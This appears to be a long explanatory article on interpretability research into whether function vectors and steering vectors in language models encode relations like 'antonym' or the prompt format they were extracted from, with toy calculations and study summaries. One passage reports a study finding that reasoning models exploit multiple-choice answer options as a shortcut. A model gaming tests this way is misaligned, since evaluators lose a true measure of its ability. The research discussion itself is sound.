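# Do steering vectors encode abstract relations or the format of the prompts they came from?

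## What are steering vectors, and what would it mean for one to encode a relation?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) to change what it writes. To make one, they run the same model on prompts that show some behaviour, record the activations at one place in the network and average them. They then add this average, or the difference between two such averages, to the activations when the model runs on a new prompt. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) lists refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (flattering the user) among the behaviours that people have changed this way.

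Some of these vectors are averages over prompts that illustrate a relation between words, such as "opposite of". The prompts may also share a format. For example, they might all be in English, with "Q:" before each word and "A:" before its opposite. The vector could therefore encode the relation, the format, or a mixture of the two. Anyone who wants to use a vector from one kind of prompt on another needs to know which it encodes.

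### The parts of the model that matter

A language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Current models are mostly transformers, which process the text in a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a vector, thousands of numbers long in the larger models, and every layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running total, called the residual stream, as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The residual stream carries the output of early layers to later ones and does no processing itself.

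Two sorts of component add to the stream. Multilayer perceptrons work on one position at a time. Attention heads move information between positions, so that the vector at the last word of a prompt can come to reflect the words before it. Each layer has many heads working in parallel, and their outputs simply add up:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + a(ℓ,1) + a(ℓ,2) + … + a(ℓ,J)

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, m(ℓ) is the output of that layer's perceptron, and a(ℓ,j) is the output of head j. Because h(ℓ) is a sum in which each head has its own term, a researcher can record one term, average it over many prompts, swap it for another, or add several together and put the result back into the stream.

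To steer a model, the researcher replaces h with h + αv at a chosen layer, usually at the last token of the prompt, where v is the steering vector and the number α sets the strength. If α is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the output becomes incoherent. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved for a simplified transformer, and then checked on eleven language models, that most tokens' probabilities rise to a peak and then fall as α grows, with unrelated tokens peaking before those that belong to the target concept. The effect of v therefore depends on the strength and layer, so comparisons between two vectors depend on a fair choice of both.

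To compare the vectors themselves, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Changing a vector's length without changing its direction leaves the score unchanged. Cosine similarity can also be a target for steering. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) compares plain addition with a method that rotates the activation, keeping its length fixed, until it reaches a chosen cosine similarity with the concept's direction.

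In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use the term this way and distinguish this ability from an older measure of the same name, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

### One relation, three formats

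A relational concept is a mapping between items, such as from a word to its antonym or from a cause to its effect. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) presents seven such relations in several prompt formats. The examples in this table are made up but follow the layout of those prompts.

| Format | A worked example | The query | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|---|
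| Open-ended, English | Q: hot A: cold | Q: clean A: | dirty |
| Open-ended, French | Q: chaud A: froid | Q: propre A: | sale |
| Multiple-choice, English | Q: hot A: ? (a) late (b) cold (c) weak (d) empty Response: (b) | Q: clean A: ? (a) dirty (b) north (c) sad (d) thin Response: ( | a |

The relation is the same in every row, since the answer is always the opposite of the word in the question. The French prompts change all the content words and the language of the answer but keep the "Q:" and "A:". The multiple-choice prompts keep the English words but add new labels, brackets and three wrong answers, which Opiełka and colleagues drew from the answers to other antonym pairs. The multiple-choice prompts also have three worked examples, while the open-ended ones have five.

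The multiple-choice prompt also changes the task, because the model has to find the opposite, match it to one of four options and output a letter. "Format" therefore covers more than typography, and if two vectors differ across these formats, some of the difference may come from the extra work rather than from the brackets. Formats can also differ in whether they give examples or an instruction. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compare a list of countries with their capitals to the instruction "Map a country to its capital city". The correct answer for Egypt is Cairo with either prompt, though the two prompts share only the query.

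### Extracting a function vector

The method at the centre of the debate comes from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023; published at ICLR 2024). A function vector is a steering vector made by summing the average outputs of the attention heads that contribute most to producing a task's answer. Todd and colleagues find these heads by activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains activation patching for non-specialists as a comparison of three runs, one on each of two prompts and a third with the patch inserted. Todd and colleagues use the same logic but patch in an average over many runs instead of a single activation.

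1. Write clean prompts for the task, each with ten worked examples and a query. Keep only those on which the model ranks the correct answer first.
2. Run the model on about 100 clean prompts and record the output of every head at the last token. Average each head's output over the prompts.
3. Make corrupted prompts by shuffling the answers among the examples, so that "hot" may go with "small" and "big" with "cold". The layout and vocabulary survive, but the examples no longer illustrate any relation.
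4. Run the model on a corrupted prompt and note the probability of the correct answer to the query. Run it again with one head's output replaced by that head's clean average. The gain in probability is the head's causal indirect effect (CIE) on that prompt.
5. Average the CIE over corrupted prompts and over tasks. This gives the head's average indirect effect, or AIE.
6. Take the heads with the highest AIE and, for each task, add up their clean averages. The sum is the task's function vector.

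To illustrate the arithmetic with made-up numbers, suppose a model has three heads and the researcher uses two tasks, antonyms and capitals, with two corrupted prompts each.

| Probability of the correct answer | Antonym 1 | Antonym 2 | Capital 1 | Capital 2 | AIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | |
| Patch head A | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Patch head B | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
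| Patch head C | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Head A's effects are 0.30, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.12, which average to 0.20. Heads A and C qualify, but B does not. If the residual stream had only two dimensions, and the mean outputs on clean antonym prompts were (2, 1) for A and (1, 2) for C, the antonym function vector would be their sum, (3, 3). The capitals vector would be the sum of the same two heads' mean outputs on the capitals prompts.

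The real procedure keeps a much smaller fraction of the heads. Todd and colleagues kept 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and is the smallest model they tested. They kept 20 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 100 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Opiełka and colleagues average the AIE over all their formats rather than over one. Their sample corrupted prompt also swaps the inputs (House → Cold, Eagle → Small), whereas Todd and colleagues shuffle the answers.

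Patching screens out heads whose output depends only on the template. Clean and corrupted prompts share a template, so such a head would have the same output in both, patching it would change nothing, and its AIE would be zero. But a head that passes this screen can still carry format information in its output. Suppose that in the toy case the first dimension tracks opposition and the second tracks the "Q:/A:" layout. Heads A and C pass because of the first dimension, but the procedure adds up their whole outputs, including the second dimension. The resulting vector, (3, 3), has as large a component for layout as for opposition. None of the six steps would reveal this, because every prompt involved has the same layout.

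### Subtracting a baseline

The other common recipe works on the whole residual stream at one layer, with no selection of heads, and it subtracts. Its forerunner, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), takes a single pair of prompts, such as one expressing love and one expressing hate, and uses the difference between their activations. The mean-difference vector extends this to two sets of prompts. Average the activations on the set that shows the concept, average them on the set that does not, and subtract:

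v = μ₊ − μ₋

Taimeskhanov and colleagues write that the second set can contain either prompts that show the opposite of the concept or arbitrary prompts that lack it.

The subtraction removes whatever the two sets of prompts have in common, which can include the format. In the toy dimensions, if synonym prompts in the same "Q:/A:" layout give (−2, 3), then antonym minus synonym is (5, 0), and the layout component is gone. But the vector now represents "antonym rather than synonym", so its meaning depends on the baseline as much as on the target. If the baseline is instead ordinary prose with almost no layout, say (0, 0), the subtraction removes nothing and the vector stays at (3, 3). This is a format confound, where a feature of the format varies along with the concept in the extraction data, so the vector may capture either one. Whether a mean-difference vector excludes format therefore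 depends on its two sets of prompts, while a function vector involves no subtraction that could remove it.

### What the early experiments showed

Two groups found task-carrying vectors independently in 2023. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", for which the right continuation is "Yellow". They wanted to know whether the model first boils the examples down to a rule and then applies the rule to the query. To separate the two stages they put a dummy query, such as "Plum", after the examples, and saved the residual stream at the final arrow partway up the stack. They then ran the model on the real query and an arrow, with no examples, and overwrote the arrow's activation with the saved one. (Overwriting is a stronger intervention than steering, which leaves the original activation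 in place and adds to it.)

Across 18 tasks and seven models, patching in the saved vector kept about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy of normal in-context learning, while the models without examples or patch reached only 10 to 20 percent. For antonyms in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, accuracy was 19 percent with no examples, 74 percent with the patch and 80 percent with the examples. The vector could also override examples in the prompt. When the prompt demonstrated the past tense and Hendel and colleagues patched in the vector for "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95 percent of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, the model followed the vector 77 and 78 percent of the time.

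They also tested whether the vectors were stable by making 50 for each task, with different examples and dummy queries each time. The vectors clustered by task, which is good evidence that the particular words matter little. The test didn't measure the effect of format, because every prompt in the paper used the same arrow layout, including both the prompts the vectors were taken from and the prompts they were inserted into.

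Todd and colleagues began with a method close to Hendel's. Adding the average activation from antonym prompts at layer 12 of GPT-J made the model produce correct antonyms 24.3 percent of the time when given a word with no examples. Function vectors did better. The next table gives averages over six tasks, counting only queries the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples.

| | Shuffled examples | No examples |
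|---|---|---|
| GPT-J alone | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J + average activation | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J + function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 (70B) alone | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 (70B) + function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

Todd and colleagues then tested whether the vectors depend on the template. They took vectors from prompts in the "Q:/A:" layout and tried them on GPT-J in 20 other layouts. Average accuracy was 76.2 percent with shuffled examples and 40.0 percent with none, compared with 32.3 and 6.2 percent for the model alone. They call this similar to the results with the original template. That description is generous for shuffled examples, and without examples accuracy fell from 57.5 to 40.0 percent, a loss of nearly a third. The 20 templates are also closely related. The templates, listed in an appendix, differ in labels and separators, such as "question:" and "answer:", "Input:"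 and "Output:", "x:" and "f(x):", or a line break in place of a bar. All are open-ended, and none changes the language of the task.

Todd and colleagues also tested the antonym vector on natural text. They put a word into an ordinary sentence, added the vector while GPT-J generated the next five tokens, and checked whether the word's antonym appeared. With "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", adding the vector raised the rate from 0.3 to 67.7 percent. The rate rose from 2.4 to 52.7 percent even with "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", which should be followed by a synonym. These sentences contain no example pairs and no "Q:", so the vector's effect cannot depend on its old template being in the new prompt. The English–French vector sometimes made the model translate the whole sentence, which Todd and colleagues take as a sign that it held more than the one-word task.

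A short argument in the same paper is a major reason these vectors look abstract. Researchers had earlier found that some relations between word embeddings correspond to a fixed offset, so that adding one vector to a country's embedding gives a point near its capital's embedding. Antonymy cannot be a fixed offset, because if hot + v = cold and cold + v = hot, then 2v = 0, so v must be zero. Yet one antonym function vector works in both directions. Adding it in the last layers has almost no effect, so it seems to trigger some computation in the layers after the one where it is added. Todd and colleagues concluded that function vectors trigger "nonlinear execution of abstract functions".

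Yin and Steinhardt later disabled heads in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Disabling the function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy much more than disabling induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The gap grew with model size. So the vectors caused the model to perform the task, worked in prompts unlike their source prompts, and came from heads that the model relies on in normal use. Opiełka and colleagues observe that researchers often went on to treat function vectors as encodings of the underlying concept.

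But in the argument about antonyms, "abstract" means "not reducible to an offset between words", not "free of format". The transfer tests don't establish that the vectors are free of format either, because they change the format of the prompt that receives the vector but not the format of the prompts that supply it. Todd and colleagues included a multiple-choice commonsense quiz among their 40 or so tasks, but no relation appears in both open-ended and multiple-choice form, so there was no pair of vectors to compare. It was also unclear how the vectors form. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still calls the mechanism "poorly understood", and conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. If that is right, it would be a little surprising if the vector carried none of the examples' format.

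### Four things the vector might hold

To encode "opposite of" in a strong sense, a vector should meet three requirements: adding it makes the model produce opposites of new words, adding vectors for other relations does not, and prompts that show the relation in a different format yield the same vector. The early experiments mostly address the first two requirements, and testing the third distinguishes between four hypotheses.

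- **Relation only.** The vector stands for "antonym" and nothing else.
- **Format only.** The vector stands for "open-ended English question", and any relation shown in that format would give the same one.
- **Relation plus format.** The vector is a sum of two parts, one for "antonym" and one for the format, and the antonym part is the same in every format.
- **Relation-in-a-format.** The vector stands for "antonym in multiple-choice form" as a unit. Its counterpart for open-ended prompts is a separate unit, with no common part that a simple subtraction could expose.

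We can work out what each hypothesis predicts using four dimensions at right angles: opposition, synonymy, open-ended form and multiple-choice form. Under relation plus format, with both parts of equal length, the open-ended antonym vector is (1, 0, 1, 0) and the multiple-choice one is (1, 0, 0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0.5. Under relation-in-a-format, each combination of relation and format has its own dimension instead. These assumptions give the following idealised predictions.

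| Hypothesis | Same relation, different format | Different relation, same format | Antonym vector from French prompts, added to an English prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation only | 1 | 0 | English opposites |
| Format only | 0 | 1 | French words, with no preference for opposites |
| Relation plus format | 0.5 | 0.5 | A push towards opposites and a push towards French |
| Relation-in-a-format | 0 | 0 | French opposites, or little effect |

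The format-only hypothesis already looks unlikely, because a vector that encoded only the "Q:/A:" layout could not make GPT-J produce antonyms in the middle of a sentence. The other three hypotheses are compatible with the 2023 results, though for relation-in-a-format this requires a format as broad as "open-ended English", which includes both the 20 templates and the natural sentences.

Telling relation plus format from relation-in-a-format is harder than the table suggests. If the format part is three times as long as the relation part, the similarity between the two antonym vectors drops from 0.5 to 0.1, close to what relation-in-a-format predicts. The comparison in the other column still distinguishes the two, because antonym and synonym vectors from the same format would then have a similarity of 0.9. Another check is to take the multiple-choice antonym vector, subtract the multiple-choice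 synonym vector, and add the open-ended synonym vector. If the parts add, the result should be the open-ended antonym vector. Under relation-in-a-format, it should not match any particular vector. The model's behaviour may not separate the two at all, since pushing it towards both opposites and French could well produce French opposites.

A representation is invariant to format if it stays the same when only the format changes: v(antonym, multiple-choice) = v(antonym, open-ended). Only the relation-only hypothesis predicts vectors that are invariant to format but still differ between relations. A representation is equivariant if it changes with the format, but the same transformation T turns the open-ended vector into the multiple-choice vector for every relation: v(r, multiple-choice) = T(v(r, open-ended)). Under the relation-plus-format hypothesis, the vectors are equivariant, and T subtracts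 the open-ended part and adds the multiple-choice part. Under the relation-in-a-format hypothesis, they may also be equivariant, if a more complicated T, such as a rotation, works for every relation.

Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors for one relation are nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. They describe such vectors as equivariant in a looser sense, meaning that a vector's effects follow the format it came from, so an antonym vector taken from French prompts pushes the model towards French antonyms. Strict equivariance requires a single linear map T that turns each relation's vector in one format into its vector in the other. A good fit is not enough to show this, because with seven relations and a residual stream thousands of numbers wide, some linear T will almost always fit all seven pairs of vectors exactly, whether or not the model has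 any such regularity. The claim is only meaningful if a T fitted on some relations predicts the vectors for the rest.

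## Do open-ended and multiple-choice prompts yield the same function vector?

Opiełka and colleagues varied the prompts from which they extracted the vectors, whereas the 2023 transfer tests varied only the prompts that received them. They found that open-ended and multiple-choice vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal. In their larger Llama model, vectors from the same type of format were almost identical even when the relations differed.

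### Seven relations in three formats

The seven relations are antonym (hot → cold), category (apple → fruit), cause and effect (rain → wet), synonym (big → large), translation (house → maison), past tense (run → ran) and plural (cat → cats). Each relation appears in open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple-choice English. This gives 21 datasets of 50 prompts each, or 1,050 prompts in total. To save computation, the longer multiple-choice prompts contain three worked examples instead of five.

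Most of the word pairs come from the datasets of Todd and colleagues. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the category and cause-effect pairs, and the translation service DeepL supplied the French and Spanish translations. Each multiple-choice question lists the right answer in a random position among randomly chosen wrong options. For example, the options for the antonym of "spherical" are "unconstitutional", "flat", "demand" and "healthy".

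Opiełka and colleagues ran all the prompts through four models: Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. They built their function vectors from far fewer heads than Todd and colleagues did. For the similarity matrix, they used five heads in Llama 70B, two in Qwen 72B and one in each of the smaller models. They also computed a separate function vector for each prompt by summing the chosen heads' outputs, rather than averaging over prompts, so each model yields 1,050 vectors to compare.

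### How to read a similarity matrix

A similarity matrix has one row and one column for each prompt, and each cell holds the cosine similarity between two prompts' vectors. The table below is a made-up matrix for four prompts that follows the relation-plus-format hypothesis, with the format part three times as long as the relation part.

| | Antonym, open-ended | Category, open-ended | Antonym, multiple-choice | Category, multiple-choice |
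|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open-ended | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Category, open-ended | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Antonym, multiple-choice | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Category, multiple-choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The diagonal is all ones because it compares each vector with itself, and the halves on either side mirror each other. The other high values fall in two square blocks, one for the open-ended prompts and one for the multiple-choice prompts, so these vectors group by format. If they grouped by relation, the high values would be in the cells that now hold 0.1. A matrix for 1,050 prompts works the same way, except that colours replace the numbers and the blocks appear as warm patches.

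### Function vectors group by format

The real matrix for Llama 70B has much the same pattern. Function vectors from the same format type have a mean cosine similarity of 0.90. Pairs that share a relation can't account for this average, because about six in seven of the pairs illustrate two different relations. Even if every same-relation pair had a similarity of 1, the different-relation pairs would have to average 0.88. The open-ended and multiple-choice vectors for the same relation are nearly orthogonal, a result that Opiełka and colleagues report for several of their models.

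This rules out the relation-only hypothesis, which predicted a similarity of 1 where the experiment found one close to 0. It also shows that the idealised version of relation-in-a-format was too simple. Under that version, the vectors for antonyms and plurals in the same format should have had nothing in common, but a large part of each vector is shared by all the relations in its format.

The vectors split mainly by question type rather than by language. In a smaller forerunner of the study, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) found that open-ended vectors for antonyms and categories grouped by relation across languages, while the multiple-choice prompts for both relations formed a separate group. The forerunner's methods also address some concerns about the later design. Every format used five examples, so the difference between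 three and five examples cannot explain the grouping. The function vectors were built from 20 heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 100 in the larger one, so the split does not depend on using very few heads. The format used to choose the heads also seems to matter little, since the top 100 heads ranked by their effect on English antonyms alone overlapped by 89 percent with the top 100 ranked by their effect on antonyms in all three formats.

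### What a multiple-choice question adds

Multiple choice adds steps to the computation, as Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix, although they write that they vary only the "surface format" of the prompts. One of these steps is symbol binding, a separate skill that consists of matching the chosen answer to its letter. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) isolated it with questions that contain their own answers, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four colours labelled A to D. Every model they tested could answer "yellow" when there were no options, but some did badly when they had to give the letter. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, went from near chance to nearly perfect on the lettered questions between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps.

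*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) had already reported signs of this in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, the 7-billion-parameter model got 32 percent when scored on the text of the answers, but 26 percent, about chance, when scored on the letters. The 70-billion-parameter model got 65 percent on the text and 68 percent on the letters.

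Models also seem to select an option and bind it to a letter at different points in the prompt. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained linear probes (simple classifiers on a model's activations) to predict the winning option in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B. They then reassigned the letters without reordering the options. At the line break after the last option, the probes could still identify the position of the right answer but not its new letter. Near the end of the prompt, after "Answer: (", they could identify the new letter but not the position. Patching the probed part of the activations had a negligible effect at the line break and a large one at the final bracket.

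This matters for function vectors because Opiełka and colleagues record the heads at the last token, and their multiple-choice prompts also end in an opening bracket. At that point the model has to produce a word with a particular meaning if the prompt is open-ended, or the letter of an option it has probably already selected if the prompt is multiple-choice. Heads that raise the probability of the right answer could therefore have quite different functions in the two cases, even if the model used the same representation of "antonym" earlier.

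The selection step also has its own mechanism. *Listening to the Wise Few* (Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov et al., 2024) studied it in 24 models, including members of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and found attention heads in the middle layers that compare the end of the prompt with the end of each option and copy information from the best match. These "select-and-copy" heads match options by meaning, regardless of the symbols that label them, and setting their outputs to zero reduces accuracy to nearly random. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong et al., 2026) reports that a few middle-layer heads in Llama 3, Qwen 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 copy whichever option they attend to.

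A model's choice can also depend on the whole list of options. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* that a model may select the least wrong option even when none stands out as right. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* reports that the options tend to influence the answer more than the question does.

A forum post, *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, gives evidence that models answering multiple-choice questions do more than mark each option as right or wrong while processing it. When the question comes after the options, the model generally cannot mark them this way, yet Llama 3 models rely on nearly the same heads in either order. The author ranked heads only by their direct effect on the output, and notes that this could miss a mark that affects the output indirectly.

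### Answering with a word instead of a letter

The simplest explanation for the split is that the model outputs a letter in one format and a word in the other. No particular letter could be responsible, because the right answer's position is random, so two prompts have the same answer letter only about a quarter of the time. But the multiple-choice vectors could still share something like "answer with a letter".

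Opiełka and colleagues removed the option letters from the multiple-choice prompts they gave Llama 70B. They put each option on its own line, and the worked examples gave the answer as a word. For example, the four options for "spherical" were followed by "Response: flat". The function vectors from these prompts still clustered by format, so the clustering does not come from having to output a letter, and symbol binding cannot be the whole explanation either.

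The control keeps the selection step, since the model still has to find the answer in a list and copy it. In their 2025 paper, Opiełka and colleagues attributed the split to two differences: multiple-choice answers are letters, and they are already in the prompt. The control removes only the first difference. The researchers also found that the heads behind function vectors were particularly sensitive to whether the model had to extract its answer from the prompt or produce a new word. Select-and-copy heads would be useful with or without letters, so the second difference is a plausible explanation for the remaining split.

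The control also keeps the words "Instruction:" and "Response:", which the open-ended prompts do not have. Researchers could separate the effects of copying and layout by using open-ended prompts that mention the answer in a sentence, with no list of options. If the vectors from those prompts moved towards the multiple-choice group, copying would be the better explanation.

### One vector for each relation and format

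Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors do represent the task, but at a low level of abstraction, as "antonym in MC [multiple-choice] format" rather than simply "antonym". Some theories of in-context learning assume that a model retrieves a single vector a(f) for each function f, such as "give the antonym". Opiełka and colleagues instead propose a(f, φ), where φ is the format. This is close to the relation-in-a-format hypothesis, though the relations in each format overlap a lot.

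Their most direct evidence comes from looking at the heads separately. A sum over five heads might differ between formats only because some heads matter for multiple-choice prompts and others for open-ended ones. To check this, they ranked the heads of Llama 70B once for each format. Three heads were in the top ten for all three formats, and six were in the top ten for multiple-choice alone. If function vectors contained a format-free representation of the relation, the three shared heads would be the most likely place to find it.

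The common heads grouped multiple-choice prompts by relation more clearly than the six multiple-choice heads did, although the outputs for different relations were still very similar. But the common heads' outputs for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. So the vectors for the two formats don't differ only because they come from different heads. This result fits a(f, φ) well, although two vectors with low cosine similarity can still share a small component.

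### How far the result extends

All the relations link single words or two-word phrases, so the experiment doesn't test relations between sentences or longer passages. Apart from the control, it also uses only one multiple-choice layout, and other layouts may change the computation again. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo 7B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B at first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, and switched to the letters in the prompt only in late layers. It is unclear whether unusual labels would produce another function vector, or how much two layouts must differ to count as different values of φ.

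The four models date from 2024. *From Stories to Features* (2026) reports a related result for the newer Qwen3-8B, where changing the chat format shifted the vectors for 1,036 concepts largely along a few common directions. However, that paper studied different kinds of vectors and formats.

The wrong options are a more serious limitation. Because they are random answers to other questions, usually only one option has anything to do with the word in the question. A model can pick "flat" for "spherical" because it is the only word about shape, without using the idea of an opposite. The same shortcut works for the other relations, because "ran" is the only option related to "run" and "maison" is the only one related to "house". Models do use such clues. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* tested 27 language models with and without answer options and found that reasoning models are especially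 good at exploiting the options.

If the models in this experiment took the shortcut, all seven relations would become nearly the same task in multiple-choice form, that of choosing the related word. Their function vectors would then be similar because the tasks were similar, not because the vectors recorded the format. The shortcut cannot explain all of the results, since the common heads still distinguished the relations to some degree within multiple-choice prompts. But it could account for much of the similarity between relations in that format, and for some of the distance from the open-ended vectors. Harder options would settle whether it does. If the choices for "hot" were "cold", "warm", "heat" and "summer", the model would have to use the relation to find the antonym.

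## Does low similarity between two vectors show that they share no concept?

Harder options would improve the prompts but wouldn't settle how to interpret a low cosine similarity. Two vectors can contain exactly the same representation of a relation and still be nearly orthogonal if each also contains a much larger component that the other lacks. Opiełka and colleagues nonetheless treat the near-orthogonality of open-ended and multiple-choice vectors as a sign that the two share no abstract representation of "antonym".

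### A vector in three parts

Write the vector for relation c in format f as a sum:

v(c, f) = r(c) + s(f) + i(c, f)

The relation part r(c) is the same in every format, and the format part s(f) is the same for every relation. The interaction i(c, f) is specific to one combination of relation and format, such as "antonym in multiple-choice form". Any set of vectors fits this equation, because the interaction can equal whatever the other parts leave over. The hypotheses differ in which parts are large. Under the relation-plus-format hypothesis, the interaction is zero. Under the relation-in-a-format hypothesis, the relation part is zero, so only the interaction distinguishes antonyms from plurals.

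In the made-up similarity matrix shown earlier, each vector is the sum of a relation part of length 1 and a format part of length 3, with no interaction between them, and all the different parts are at right angles to one another. (Opiełka and colleagues do not make this calculation.) Each vector then has a squared length of 1² + 3² = 10. Vectors for two relations in the same format share only the format part, so their dot product is 9 and their cosine similarity is 9/10. Vectors for the same relation in two formats share only the relation part, so their dot product is 1 and their cosine similarity is 1/10. This similarity is low even though the relation part is identical in both vectors, because that part makes up only a tenth of each vector's squared length.

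With a relation part of length ρ and a format part of length σ, different relations in the same format have similarity σ²/(ρ² + σ²), and the same relation in different formats has similarity ρ²/(ρ² + σ²). These add up to 1, so when the first is high, the second must be low, even if the relation part is fully shared. In Llama 70B, different relations in the same format type had a mean similarity of at least about 0.88, so the sum model would predict at most about 0.12 for the same relation across formats. Relation-in-a-format predicts 0, and "nearly orthogonal" could describe either value.

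High similarity can mislead in the same way. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compares function vectors for one task, extracted from Qwen3-8B using prompts in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The similarities were consistently high, which the paper interprets as a function shared across languages. That may be right, but with only one task, anything else the prompts have in common would also raise the similarity.

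### Subtracting each format's average

One way to separate the hypotheses is to centre the vectors by format, which means subtracting from each vector the average over all the relations in its format. This removes the format component, because it is the same in every vector from that format.

Suppose each vector has four dimensions, representing opposition, synonymy, open-ended form and multiple-choice form. The open-ended antonym and synonym vectors are (1, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 1, 3, 0). Subtracting their average, (0.5, 0.5, 3, 0), turns the antonym vector into (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0). The multiple-choice vectors are (1, 0, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 0, 3), and subtracting their average also turns the antonym vector into (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0). This raises the cosine similarity between the two antonym vectors from 0.1 to 1.

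If only the interaction carries the relation, "antonym" has a separate dimension in each format, and centring can't make the two vectors similar. The next table compares the two cases. In both, the format part has length 3 and the part that carries the relation has length 1.

| Cosine similarity | Relation plus format | Relation-in-a-format |
|---|---|---|
| Same relation, same format | 1 | 1 |
| Different relation, same format | 0.9 | 0.9 |
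| Same relation, different format | 0.1 | 0 |
| Different relation, different format | 0 | 0 |
| Same relation, different format, after centring | 1 | 0 |

The hypotheses differ by 0.1 in one row before centring, but centring increases the difference to the maximum possible for two hypotheses about a shared part.

The truth may be a mixture. If the interaction has length ι, the similarity after centring is ρ²/(ρ² + ι²), the proportion of the relation-specific signal that the formats share. With equal relation and interaction parts it would be 0.5. Researchers could also estimate this figure from an existing similarity matrix, provided the vectors are about equally long in each format. They would subtract the fourth row of the table from the third, subtract the second from the first, and divide the one result by the other. For relation plus format, that is 0.1/0.1, or 1. (For the first row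 they should compare different prompts, not each prompt with itself.)

### Why function vectors keep the format part

A function vector sums raw head outputs with nothing subtracted, so it keeps all three parts. A mean difference between two relations in the same format keeps less:

v(c, f) − v(c′, f) = r(c) − r(c′) + i(c, f) − i(c′, f)

The format part cancels, while the interaction stays. Centring by format is the same operation with all the relations as the baseline.

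The choice of baseline matters, because subtracting a more general average removes less. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) modelled each activation as the sum of a behaviour, an offset common to all activations, and noise. They removed the offset by subtracting the average activation over a sample of training text. Before this subtraction, the five tokens that best matched GPT-2 XL's average activation were the same for fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, and included "unthinkable" and "enormous". Afterwards, the fantasy vector matched "enchanted" and "magical", and the sports vector matched "victorious".

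The method also made averaged activations better at getting the model to perform tasks. Across six tasks in GPT-J, with no examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 29.2 to 45.7 percent, mostly from large gains on capitals and English–French translation. So a large shared component can hide the part of a vector that matters. But the average of general text contains little that is specific to multiple-choice questions, so subtracting it would leave in place most of the part of a vector that comes from the multiple-choice format.

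*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports a similar problem with a single baseline. Its "concept vectors" are centred averages for 136 mathematical concepts, not sums of selected heads. When the vectors used one baseline collection of texts, the mean similarity between concepts ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across four models. Subtracting the average over all the concepts necessarily brought this mean to 0, but it also gave the best separation between related and unrelated concepts in every model.

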